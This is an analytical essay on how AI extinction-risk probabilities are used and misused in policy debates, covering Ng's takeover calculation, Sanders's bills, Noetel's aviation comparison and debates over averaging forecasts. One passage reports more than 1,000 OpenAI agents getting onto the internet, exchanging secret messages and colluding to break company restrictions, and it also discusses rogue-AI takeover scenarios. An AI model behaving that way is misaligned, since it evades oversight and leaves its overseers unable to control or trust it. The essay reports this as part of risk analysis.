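Sanders also convened a panel of American and Chinese computer scientists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, all four panellists agreed that prominent warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated. Tegmark said that the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI development was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". The article reports Hinton's and Tegmark's figures one after the other, but they are estimates of different risks, because some people could survive a collapse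 of civilisation and Tegmark assumed that governments do not regulate AI.

### One in ten million

Opponents of regulation have presented numbers to Congress too. In late 2023, Senate leaders held a series of AI Insight Forums, which were not formal hearings but for which speakers submitted written statements. One came from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical devices, but not for the underlying technology. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he estimated the chance of an AI takeover causing human extinction within 100 years by multiplying three probabilities:

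1. One of the world's top AI systems "goes rogue" and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%).
2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%).
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

The result is 1 in 10 million, or 0.00001%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 38,000 times as high.

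Ng shows every step, which few people do when they give a probability of extinction, so readers who disagree can put in their own numbers. Small changes to these numbers can greatly change the result. Raising each probability tenfold makes the result a thousand times higher, or 1 in 10,000.

The second and third probabilities should also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a top AI system has gone rogue, companies may have made the same mistake with similar systems, and a system able to avoid detection is probably more capable in other ways. Someone could accept Ng's 0.1% for the first step but put the second at 50% and the third at 10%, and get 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his figure.

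However, the total cannot exceed 0.1%, whatever numbers are used for the later steps. Anyone who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% must therefore either think the first step is more likely than Ng does or expect AI to cause extinction in some other way. Ng chose a low number for the first step because the AI systems of 2023 already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. But his estimate covers a century, and what those systems knew is weak evidence about systems built decades later.

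The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The incident is a reason to doubt that AI systems can be relied on to report each other, though it doesn't show that a rival's AI would have stayed silent, because the agents all belonged to one company.

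Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable. He also listed bioweapons and cyberattacks as separate dangers and gave no probability for either. An opponent of regulation who cited "a 1 in 10 million chance that AI causes extinction" would be presenting one illustrative scenario as an estimate of the whole risk.

Ng used the figure selectively, though less so than he could have. He told senators that "even some AI scientists" overestimate the risk, so they knew that higher estimates existed. Quoting Daniel Kahneman, he discounted those estimates by arguing that people asked about a disaster picture it vividly and then exaggerate its probability. But he did not say what the estimates were. The 5% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey was already public, and citing it would probably have made many readers examine the three steps more closely.

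Ng also warned that large companies, non-profits and individuals can all gain from exaggerating the danger. He didn't mention in the statement that he runs AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. The same reasoning would therefore count against his own low estimate.

Ng then converted his estimate of 1 in 10 million into time, writing that at that rate this cause would lead to human extinction in about a billion years. The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays constant, but the conversion makes almost any risk sound remote. The researchers' median of 5% within 100 years would become "once in 2,000 years". Few people would find that as worrying as a one in twenty chance within their grandchildren's lifetimes, though the annual risk is about the same.

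### Arguments without a number

Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, submitted *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) to the forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bourgon told senators that human extinction is the "most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment (making AI systems' goals match people's), but gave no percentage.

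Strictly, that means only that extinction is more probable than any other single outcome, but most readers will probably take it to mean more than 50%. Either way, Bourgon was describing a far higher risk than a typical researcher's 5%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not have to assume that alignment would remain unsolved. Even so, the statement omits that most researchers in the field's best-known survey were much less worried. This omission can mislead readers as much when the estimate is in words as when it is a number.

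Bourgon proposed giving the government the power to license the most advanced AI development, creating a registry of advanced chips, and reaching an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe. However, according to the statement, present-day AI systems posed no existential threat.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also gave no probability. In a briefing to the same forum, Omaar (2023) advised policymakers to remain "clear-eyed in the face of grandiose, uncertain claims". Much of the briefing compares fears about AI with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. This did not happen, and Omaar argues that halting physics research because of a possible disaster would have been misguided.

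This comparison comes close to citing a low probability. Readers know that the black hole never appeared, so they may conclude that AI is equally unlikely to destroy the world. But one false alarm can't show how likely a different danger is, and a reader could just as easily pick a warning that proved right.

But Omaar did not draw that conclusion. The briefing says that the absence of a catastrophe is no reason to ignore potential risks, and that policymakers can't know whether the worried experts or the dismissive ones are right. It suggests an institute to develop tests for artificial general intelligence and alert the world if anyone built it. AI companies would take part voluntarily.

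Calling a risk uncertain or speculative is a claim about the evidence, and someone who believes it can still favour precautions. Giving a low probability is a claim about the danger itself, which other people can compare with their own estimates. The two have the same effect only on readers who treat an unproven risk as zero. Legislators may often do this, since they have many proven problems to deal with, and in that case opponents of regulation benefit from leaving out numbers. The same uncertainty helps advocates when readers want companies to prove that AI is safe before they build it.

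Advocates of the toughest proposal have also made their case without a probability. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned. Neither the press release nor the summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), contains a probability of extinction from superintelligence, though one would be more relevant to this bill than to one about data centres. The press release argues mainly from recent incidents in which AI systems escaped human control and hacked other companies.

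Incidents are better evidence than guesses in one respect, because investigators can check what happened. But an incident doesn't show how likely a much larger disaster is. The press release says that people have used AI to create new viruses, that this shows AI could be used to develop bioweapons, and that these might kill tens of millions. Only the first claim is about something that has happened, and the release doesn't say how probable the deaths are.

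After Coxon's resignation, Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Common Dreams quotes him as adding, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence". He had already announced the bill, so the resignation can't have prompted it, though earlier warnings from the industry may have. The quoted statement doesn't include Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%.

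A comparison can also take the place of a number. In a letter asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and "almost like a doomsday device". Ng had complained about comparisons with nuclear weapons three years earlier. Such comparisons suggest how much damage AI might do, but not how likely that damage is.

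### California's SB 1047

The 2024 dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how both sides can argue about dangerous AI without debating its probability. According to TIME, the bill would have required companies that train large AI models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities. Four professors supported it in their *Letter to CA state leadership* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) because of the "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI". They called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime.

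The less a law requires, the smaller the risk needed to justify it, so supporters of a modest bill don't need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. Bourgon's licensing plan and the superintelligence ban would require more, so their supporters need a stronger case.

The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* began with California's leading role in technology and then called the bill "fraught with unintended consequences". The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, worked with an economist who opposed the bill to design the poll reported in its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*. In the poll's summary for voters, opponents argued that the law could concentrate power in the AI industry, that legislation should focus on current harms and that the federal government should deal with long-term risks.

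None of these arguments requires a low probability of extinction. Opponents who use the last one accept that there are long-term risks and dispute only which government should handle them. Someone who agreed with Hinton's estimate of 10–20% could have opposed the bill on that ground, although waiting for Congress would be hard to defend if Congress then did nothing.

The poll also named people and institutions on each side, and 48% of respondents sided with a group of supporters that included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times. Familiar names can make a risk seem credible, much as a number can, but a list of supporters doesn't show how high each of them thinks the risk is. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

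### How a forecast became "4,000 times"

In January 2026, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland put numbers on a comparison between AI and flying much like Harris and Raskin's. He was replying to Australia's Productivity Commission, which had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, he wrote that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, while expert assessments put its risk at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's. He added that "AI experts" put it 30,000 times higher.

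The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report from November 2025. Noetel's article gives some of the inputs but not the calculation. It says that flying kills about 150 people a year and that "expert forecasters" put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Those percentages match the median forecasts of superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%) in the 2022 tournament, where an AI catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

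The missing step is to turn these probabilities into deaths per year. Multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths, an average over all the ways the future might go. Using the tournament's extinction forecasts as well, and a world population of 8 billion, produces almost exactly the two published multiples:

| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
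|---|---|---|
| Extinction: probability × 8 billion deaths | 0.38% gives 30.4 million | 3% gives 240 million |
| Catastrophe: probability × 800 million deaths | 2% gives 16 million | 12% gives 96 million |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 46.4 million | 336 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 619,000 | 4.48 million |
| Divided by aviation's 150 deaths a year | 4,100 | 29,900 |

This is a reconstruction, and the technical report may have reached its figures differently, but a wrong method would be unlikely to match both numbers so closely. The reconstruction also fits Noetel's comparison, in the article, of the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Multiplying aviation's 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 330 per crash, roughly the number of people the largest Dreamliner carries.

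If the reconstruction is right, the calculation counts some deaths twice, because extinction also meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Removing the overlap lowers the superforecasters' multiple from 4,100 to about 3,900. Assuming that every other catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum, pushes the result in the opposite direction. Neither problem matters much compared with the choice of forecast:

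| Forecast used | Expected AI deaths as a multiple of aviation's |
|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2100 | 29,900 |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 5,900 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 4,100 |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, by 2100 (extinction only) | 630 |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 120 |
| Ng's takeover scenario, over 100 years | 0.05 |

The two forecasts for 2030 are spread over five years. They matter because Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk. The superforecasters thought very little of the danger fell before 2030, so their near-term forecasts support a multiple of about 120. The multiple of 4,000 comes from averaging in disasters that they mostly expected much later in the century, if at all.

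Ng's number reverses the comparison. A one in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 800 expected deaths over a century, or eight a year, which is about a nineteenth of aviation's toll. An opponent of regulation could therefore use Noetel's method to claim that AI is 19 times safer than flying. The arithmetic would be as valid as Noetel's, but the argument would be poor because Ng estimated only one scenario.

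The comparison also depends on how aviation risk is measured. Noetel cites both a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight and a toll of 150 deaths a year. Under the superforecasters' 2100 forecasts, the average person's annual risk of dying from AI is about 1 in 13,000. Someone who takes ten flights a year has about a 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a crash, so AI would be about 230 times as dangerous as flying for that person, rather than 4,000 times. The larger ratio comes from dividing aviation's deaths among everyone, including the many people who never fly, which makes flying look safer.

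Even so, Noetel's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact multiple. A technology 120 times as deadly as aviation would still fall far short of the safety standard that 94% of the respondents said they expected. AI would meet that standard only under a very low forecast, such as Ng's. Noetel also put the smaller of the two multiples in the headline, although 30,000 would have been more dramatic.

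The article's wording is less careful than its choice of figures. It attributes the 2–12% range to forecasters with "proven track records" in prediction tournaments. That is true of the superforecasters, who gave the 2%, but the 12% came from AI specialists. The article doesn't name the tournament or say that the forecasts date from 2022. It also says that "even the lowest of these estimates" far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The lowest estimate in its range is 2%, but a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

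The image of daily plane crashes may mislead readers most, because it suggests a steady number of deaths that are already happening. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe thinks there is a 98% chance that it won't happen. Expected deaths are a reasonable way to compare risks, and insurers do something similar, but the 600,000 deaths a year are an average over possible futures.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The question supplied both probabilities, so the answers show what people would accept if those numbers were right. They aren't evidence that the public believes the risk is 5%.

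Five months later, Noetel used another percentage to argue for action. UQ News (2026) quotes Noetel as saying that, unless something changes, there is "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a catastrophic outcome from AI in the next five years. Noetel was referring to the study of 272 experts, which also counted purely financial losses as catastrophes.

Ten per cent sounds much worse than the 2% in the January article, but it can refer to a far smaller catastrophe. At the study's threshold of a million deaths, a 10% chance comes to 100,000 expected deaths over five years, or about 130 times aviation's toll. The aviation comparison would make no sense for a purely financial catastrophe, in which nobody would die. The experts assessed each risk separately, so the total could be higher. Anyone who treated the two figures as measures of the same danger would wrongly conclude that it had grown at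 least fivefold since January.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed shortly before 12 June 2026, asked experts and superforecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Noetel could not have used the survey in January, but anyone who repeats the "4,000 times" claim today should redo the calculation with these newer forecasts.

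### Comparing the documents

The same test gives different results for these documents, and the side that the writer is on doesn't settle the answer.

| Document | Figure and its source | Outcome | Main omission | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgon, 2023 (advocate) | None, but extinction is "most likely"; own institute's view | Human extinction, if AI surpasses people before alignment is solved | Other researchers' lower estimates | Licensing of advanced AI and controls on chips |
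| Sanders, data centre bill, 2026 (advocate) | 10–20%; Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Deadline and lower estimates | Halt to new data centres |
| Sanders, newspaper article, 2026 (advocate) | "A real chance"; Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Hinton's number and all others | Halt to new data centres |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 (advocates) | None | Loss of human control | Any estimate of probability | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI |
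| Noetel, January 2026 (advocate) | 2–12% and "4,000 times"; forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Date of the forecasts and the much lower ones for 2030 | Mandatory testing, audits and incident reports |
| Ng, 2023 (opponent) | 1 in 10 million; own calculation | Extinction through an AI takeover within 100 years | Other routes to extinction and the higher survey results | Rules for uses of AI, not for the technology |
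| Omaar, 2023 (opponent) | None | Existential harm | Any estimate of probability | An institute to watch for general AI |

Sanders's bill and Ng's statement are clear cases of selective citation; each gives one person's estimate and leaves out published figures that support the opposing view. Noetel's article is a milder case because it gives a range and bases its headline on the lower end. The documents with no estimate can't be selective in this sense, although Omaar's comparison with the collider and the press release's bioweapon example encourage readers to supply their own probability.

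None of the seven documents mentions the AI Impacts median of 5%. Ng could have used it to show that most researchers don't expect extinction, and Sanders to show that concern goes well beyond Hinton. Perhaps most opponents find it too high to cite and most advocates find it too low. But there are simpler explanations, such as that a survey is hard to explain in one sentence, and other policy documents, such as the 2025 treaty proposal on superintelligence, do cite the survey.

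These hand-picked examples can show that people on both sides cite figures selectively when they try to influence the law, but not how common the practice is or which side does it more. Five of the seven documents in the table come from advocates, including three from Sanders or his office. Both of the opponents' documents were written in 2023 for the same series of Senate forums. The table includes nothing from trade associations or White House advisers, who are among the most influential opponents. Counting its selective citations would therefore mostly measure how the examples were chosen.

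Anyone making a fair count would have to choose the documents before looking at their figures. The written statements to the 2023 forums would be a manageable place to start, since they are public and the organisers invited people with opposing views. Two readers could independently apply the test to each statement, without knowing who wrote it, and record the statements that cite no probability as well as those that do.

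The researchers would also need to report two rates. The first is the share of all documents that cite a figure selectively, which would show how often legislators encounter the practice. The second is the share that leave out an important figure among only the documents that cite a probability. This rate would be better for comparing the two sides' habits, because advocates have more reason to mention extinction and would probably produce more selective citations in total even if they were just as careful as opponents.

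## Which figure suits which policy question

Few of the people who put estimates into bills, Senate statements and articles explained why they had chosen one figure over another. Such a choice can be justified, because different statistics answer different questions. The median describes typical opinion, and the share of respondents whose estimate meets a given threshold shows how widespread concern is. A government deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost needs a single probability to multiply by the size of the loss. The mean is usually the best choice for this, provided the answers are credible.

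### When the median and the mean disagree

Suppose a government consults the ten imaginary panellists, whose median estimate was 5% and whose mean was 16.3%. It is considering a measure that would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 5% of what the catastrophe would. The expected benefit is half the probability multiplied by the loss. This is 8.15% of the loss using the mean, which is more than the measure costs, but 2.5% using the median, which is only half the cost.

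The mean is the right figure if the government thinks each panellist is equally likely to be correct. There is then a one in ten chance that the true risk is 70%, a one in ten chance that it is 50%, and so on, which gives an overall risk of 16.3%. The median is a poor guide to this decision because it would still be 5% if the two most worried panellists had said 6% and 7% instead of 50% and 70%, yet most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that one of them is right.

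The mean also depends heavily on those two respondents, whose answers make up almost three-quarters of the total. Without them, the mean falls to 5.4% and the measure fails. An advocate of regulation who relies on the mean should be ready to defend the highest answers. An opponent can fairly ask whether those respondents had reasons or just picked a large round number.

The measure is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, which is its cost (5%) divided by the fraction of the risk it removes (a half). Cheaper measures need a lower probability:

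| Cost, as a share of the loss | Probability needed to justify it | Panellists with a higher estimate | Passes on the median | Passes on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 8 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5% | 3% | 6 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | 3 of 10 | No | Yes |
| 10% | 20% | 2 of 10 | No | No |

The third column shows a good use for a threshold share, because the cost of the policy determines the threshold. People who cite "at least 10%" have usually chosen 10% because it is a round number. If the panellists voted on the measure according to their own estimates, it would pass when more than half of them were above the threshold, which means the median was above it too. So the median suits the question of whether most experts would support the measure, and the mean suits the question of whether it is worth the cost.

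For this panel, the choice between the mean and the median matters only if the measure costs between 2.5% and 8.15% of the loss. If the loss is everyone alive dying, 2.5% of it is equivalent to 200 million deaths. Safety testing for AI models would cost far less than that, so a supporter of modest rules gains little by citing the mean instead of the median. The choice could matter for a long halt to AI development, because a halt might mean losing very large benefits.

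Anyone who uses the mean still has to choose which survey question to take it from. The AI Impacts survey's mean of 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment would justify the measure that costs 5%, but its mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes would not.

### Other ways to pool the answers

Some forecasters prefer to combine estimates with the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or one to four. For *n* people with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

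- Each person's odds: *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)
- Pooled odds: *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)
- Pooled probability: *O* / (1 + *O*)

The geometric mean of the odds is attractive because it gives more weight to very low estimates than the ordinary mean does. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. If the second expert lowers their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.1%.

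But it can't cope with an answer of zero. Two of the ten panellists said 0%, so the product is zero and so is the pooled probability, whatever the other eight think. To get a usable result, an analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number largely determines the answer:

| Replacement for each zero | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 0% |
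| 1% | 16.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 16.3% | 4.3% |
| One in a million | 16.3% | 1.1% |

Answers of zero are a practical problem for AI surveys. A quarter of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero. Some of them may have meant that the probability was too small to bother with, but the survey doesn't show how small.

The LessWrong essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean over the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. In one example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric method gives every event about 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to less than 100%. The essay also notes that a single unreliable person can move the geometric mean of the odds as far as they like by giving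 an extreme enough answer. On a panel of ten, one person can move the ordinary mean by at most ten percentage points.

Commenters on the essay disagreed. One reported that averaging log odds and taking the median both "far outperform" the mean on the forecasting questions they cared about. Another imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100 and a ticket looks like a bargain. A third replied that the outlier is sometimes the only person who has looked up the answer, and that nobody can tell from the numbers alone when that is the case.

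The evidence from forecasting questions deserves weight, but it comes from events that people could check and forecasters who could learn from their mistakes. Neither is possible with human extinction. For a cost-benefit decision, the ordinary mean is easier to justify. Suppose a regulator thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is 10%, but the geometric method gives zero.

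Neither method is right in every case. As the essay acknowledges, if two experts both start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, their combined estimate should be 10%, which is lower than any average of the two. AI researchers mostly draw on the same evidence, so this problem probably matters less for surveys of them.

### Bates's argument that "means are misleading"

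In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry, Alex Bates argues that "means are misleading" when a forecast depends on several steps and people's uncertainty about each one spans orders of magnitude. The essay uses Joe Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all be met for AI to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones must become powerful enough to disempower almost everyone.

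Bates asked people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of the six steps, and 42 responded. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied them. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher.

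The results cluster at the low end because the answers are multiplied together, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change that. Bates compares relying on the mean to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

An advocate could cite 18.7% from this study and an opponent 1.6%, and both figures would come from the same 42 people. To handle extreme answers, Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%, as the essay acknowledges.

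Critics objected that the simulations treat a person's six answers as unrelated. If an optimist gives every step 20% and a pessimist gives every step 95%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. A simulation that picks one of their answers at random for each step gives a mean of 3.6%, because nearly every run includes some of the optimist's answers. If one of them understands AI better than the other, mixing their answers this way produces many scenarios that neither believes in.

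Bates responded by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The results had a geometric mean of about 2.3% and an ordinary mean of about 17%, compared with 1.6% and just under 10% in the simulations, which mixed different people's answers. Mixing therefore lowered both figures, but the choice of mean made a much bigger difference.

The result also depends on the model. In Carlsmith's model, every step has to go wrong, so one low answer makes the total low. A model in which any one of several failures could cause a catastrophe would give a high total if even one answer were high. Bates acknowledges that the findings hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions".

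Critics were right that someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution should use the ordinary mean of the possible risks. But the distribution of those risks, which is Bates's main point, matters when deciding how much to spend on finding out whether the danger is real. Suppose research could show the government which of the ten panellists was right before it had to decide on the measure that costs 5%. It would adopt the measure only if the true risk was 20%, 50% or 70%. On average, it would gain 5.5% of the loss at stake, compared with 3.15% if it adopted the measure immediately. The research would therefore be worth up to 2.35% of the loss, provided the delay did no harm. If all the panellists had said 16.3%, the mean would be the same, but research to find out which of them was right would be worth nothing.

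Opponents who cite the 1.6% should not present it as a reason to do nothing. Bates writes that a low risk isn't a negligible one, and that most precautions worth taking before the essay would still be worth taking. Bates would think very hard before agreeing to donate bone marrow to a stranger if doing so carried a 1.6% chance of death.

### The case against using any estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence before acting. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI risk because a number looks as if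 it came from a method.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is past experience. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

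A forecaster can also rely on theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to one large enough to wipe out a civilisation, which nobody has recorded. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

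Without experience or theory to support an estimate, a forecaster can only ask to be trusted for a good record on other predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record could never reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%, so G would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and F and G forecast different sets of events.

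F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

This is because F and G differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. If ε is G's minimum forecast (here 0.01), the expected difference in their average scores is proportional to ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck causes much larger differences, and averaging it out requires a number of forecasts proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score (hence the hundred million) and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score (hence the trillion).

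These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so much of the luck cancels out. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 might be enough. About five of those events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten. The essay's claim that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

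This correction doesn't fix extinction forecasts, though. A test on 1,000 rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, would show whether someone exaggerates those risks, but they could still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes applies to the forecaster's record as well as to the forecast.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to err on the high side. They explain in a footnote that forecasters who are unsure between several probabilities score best by reporting the mean of their range, although the median may be closer to what most people would call their belief. A cost-benefit calculation needs the mean, so reporting it doesn't distort the result.

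Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper worry is that when billions of lives are at stake, such calculations make even a 1% risk seem to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. The worked example shows that they are right about the arithmetic, since the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a given measure. An advocate who uses this method therefore needs better evidence for a small probability than someone who only wants to describe what researchers think.

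### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and was writing in a personal capacity. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another.

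Hickman's example in the reply contains a mistake that readers can find only because she used numbers, which illustrates her point perhaps better than she intended. In the example, a person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the original estimate.

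Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while the press was still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but wars are much more common than extinctions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

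She suggests giving less attention to people who keep being surprised by AI progress. That is sensible for forecasts of AI progress, but in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-off event. This criticism seems misplaced, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to using these particular estimates to make policy.

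Aryeh Englander raises a more serious problem in a comment beneath the essay, asking whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Englander asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and adds that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

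The same doubt applies to the low estimates that opponents of regulation cite. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but by their own reasoning the figures could also be too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinize low estimates less than high ones. They argue that advocates of regulation should bear the burden of proof because they use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom, and that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people used them that way. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. Opponents also use low estimates to influence policy when they argue against a bill, even though they aren't asking the government to restrict anything.

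Another commenter pointed out that a policy decision depends on how much a measure would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't show. The worked example used a reduction of half. If the reduction were only a hundredth, even the cheapest measure in the table would need a 25% probability of catastrophe to justify it. The commenter added that the risk without precautions is hard to define, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The size of the reduction may matter more than the choice between the median and the mean, since neither shows how well a proposed law would work.

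### What a forecast is for

In his October 2026 column on p(doom), Harford asks why people make predictions. Some want to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Others want to make better decisions, but Harford argues that even an accurate number may not help them.

He gives the example of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5% would still not know whether to prepare for an engineered virus, a cyberattack or a system that escapes human control, each of which would require different laws.

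This is a good argument for describing scenarios as well as giving probabilities, but it doesn't make the probabilities useless. A government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on AI risk and how much on pandemics or nuclear war. Harford himself worries that attention to AI distracts people from such dangers, and it is hard to say whether AI gets too much attention without some idea of how large each risk is.

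He also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that could meet part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. It uses AI systems to forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters may happen often enough for people to check the forecasts. Astronomers can learn about large asteroids from small ones because they are the same kind of object, but a superintelligent system escaping human control may have little in common with an AI-assisted fraud that costs a billion pounds. A good record on the smaller losses would therefore be only modest evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

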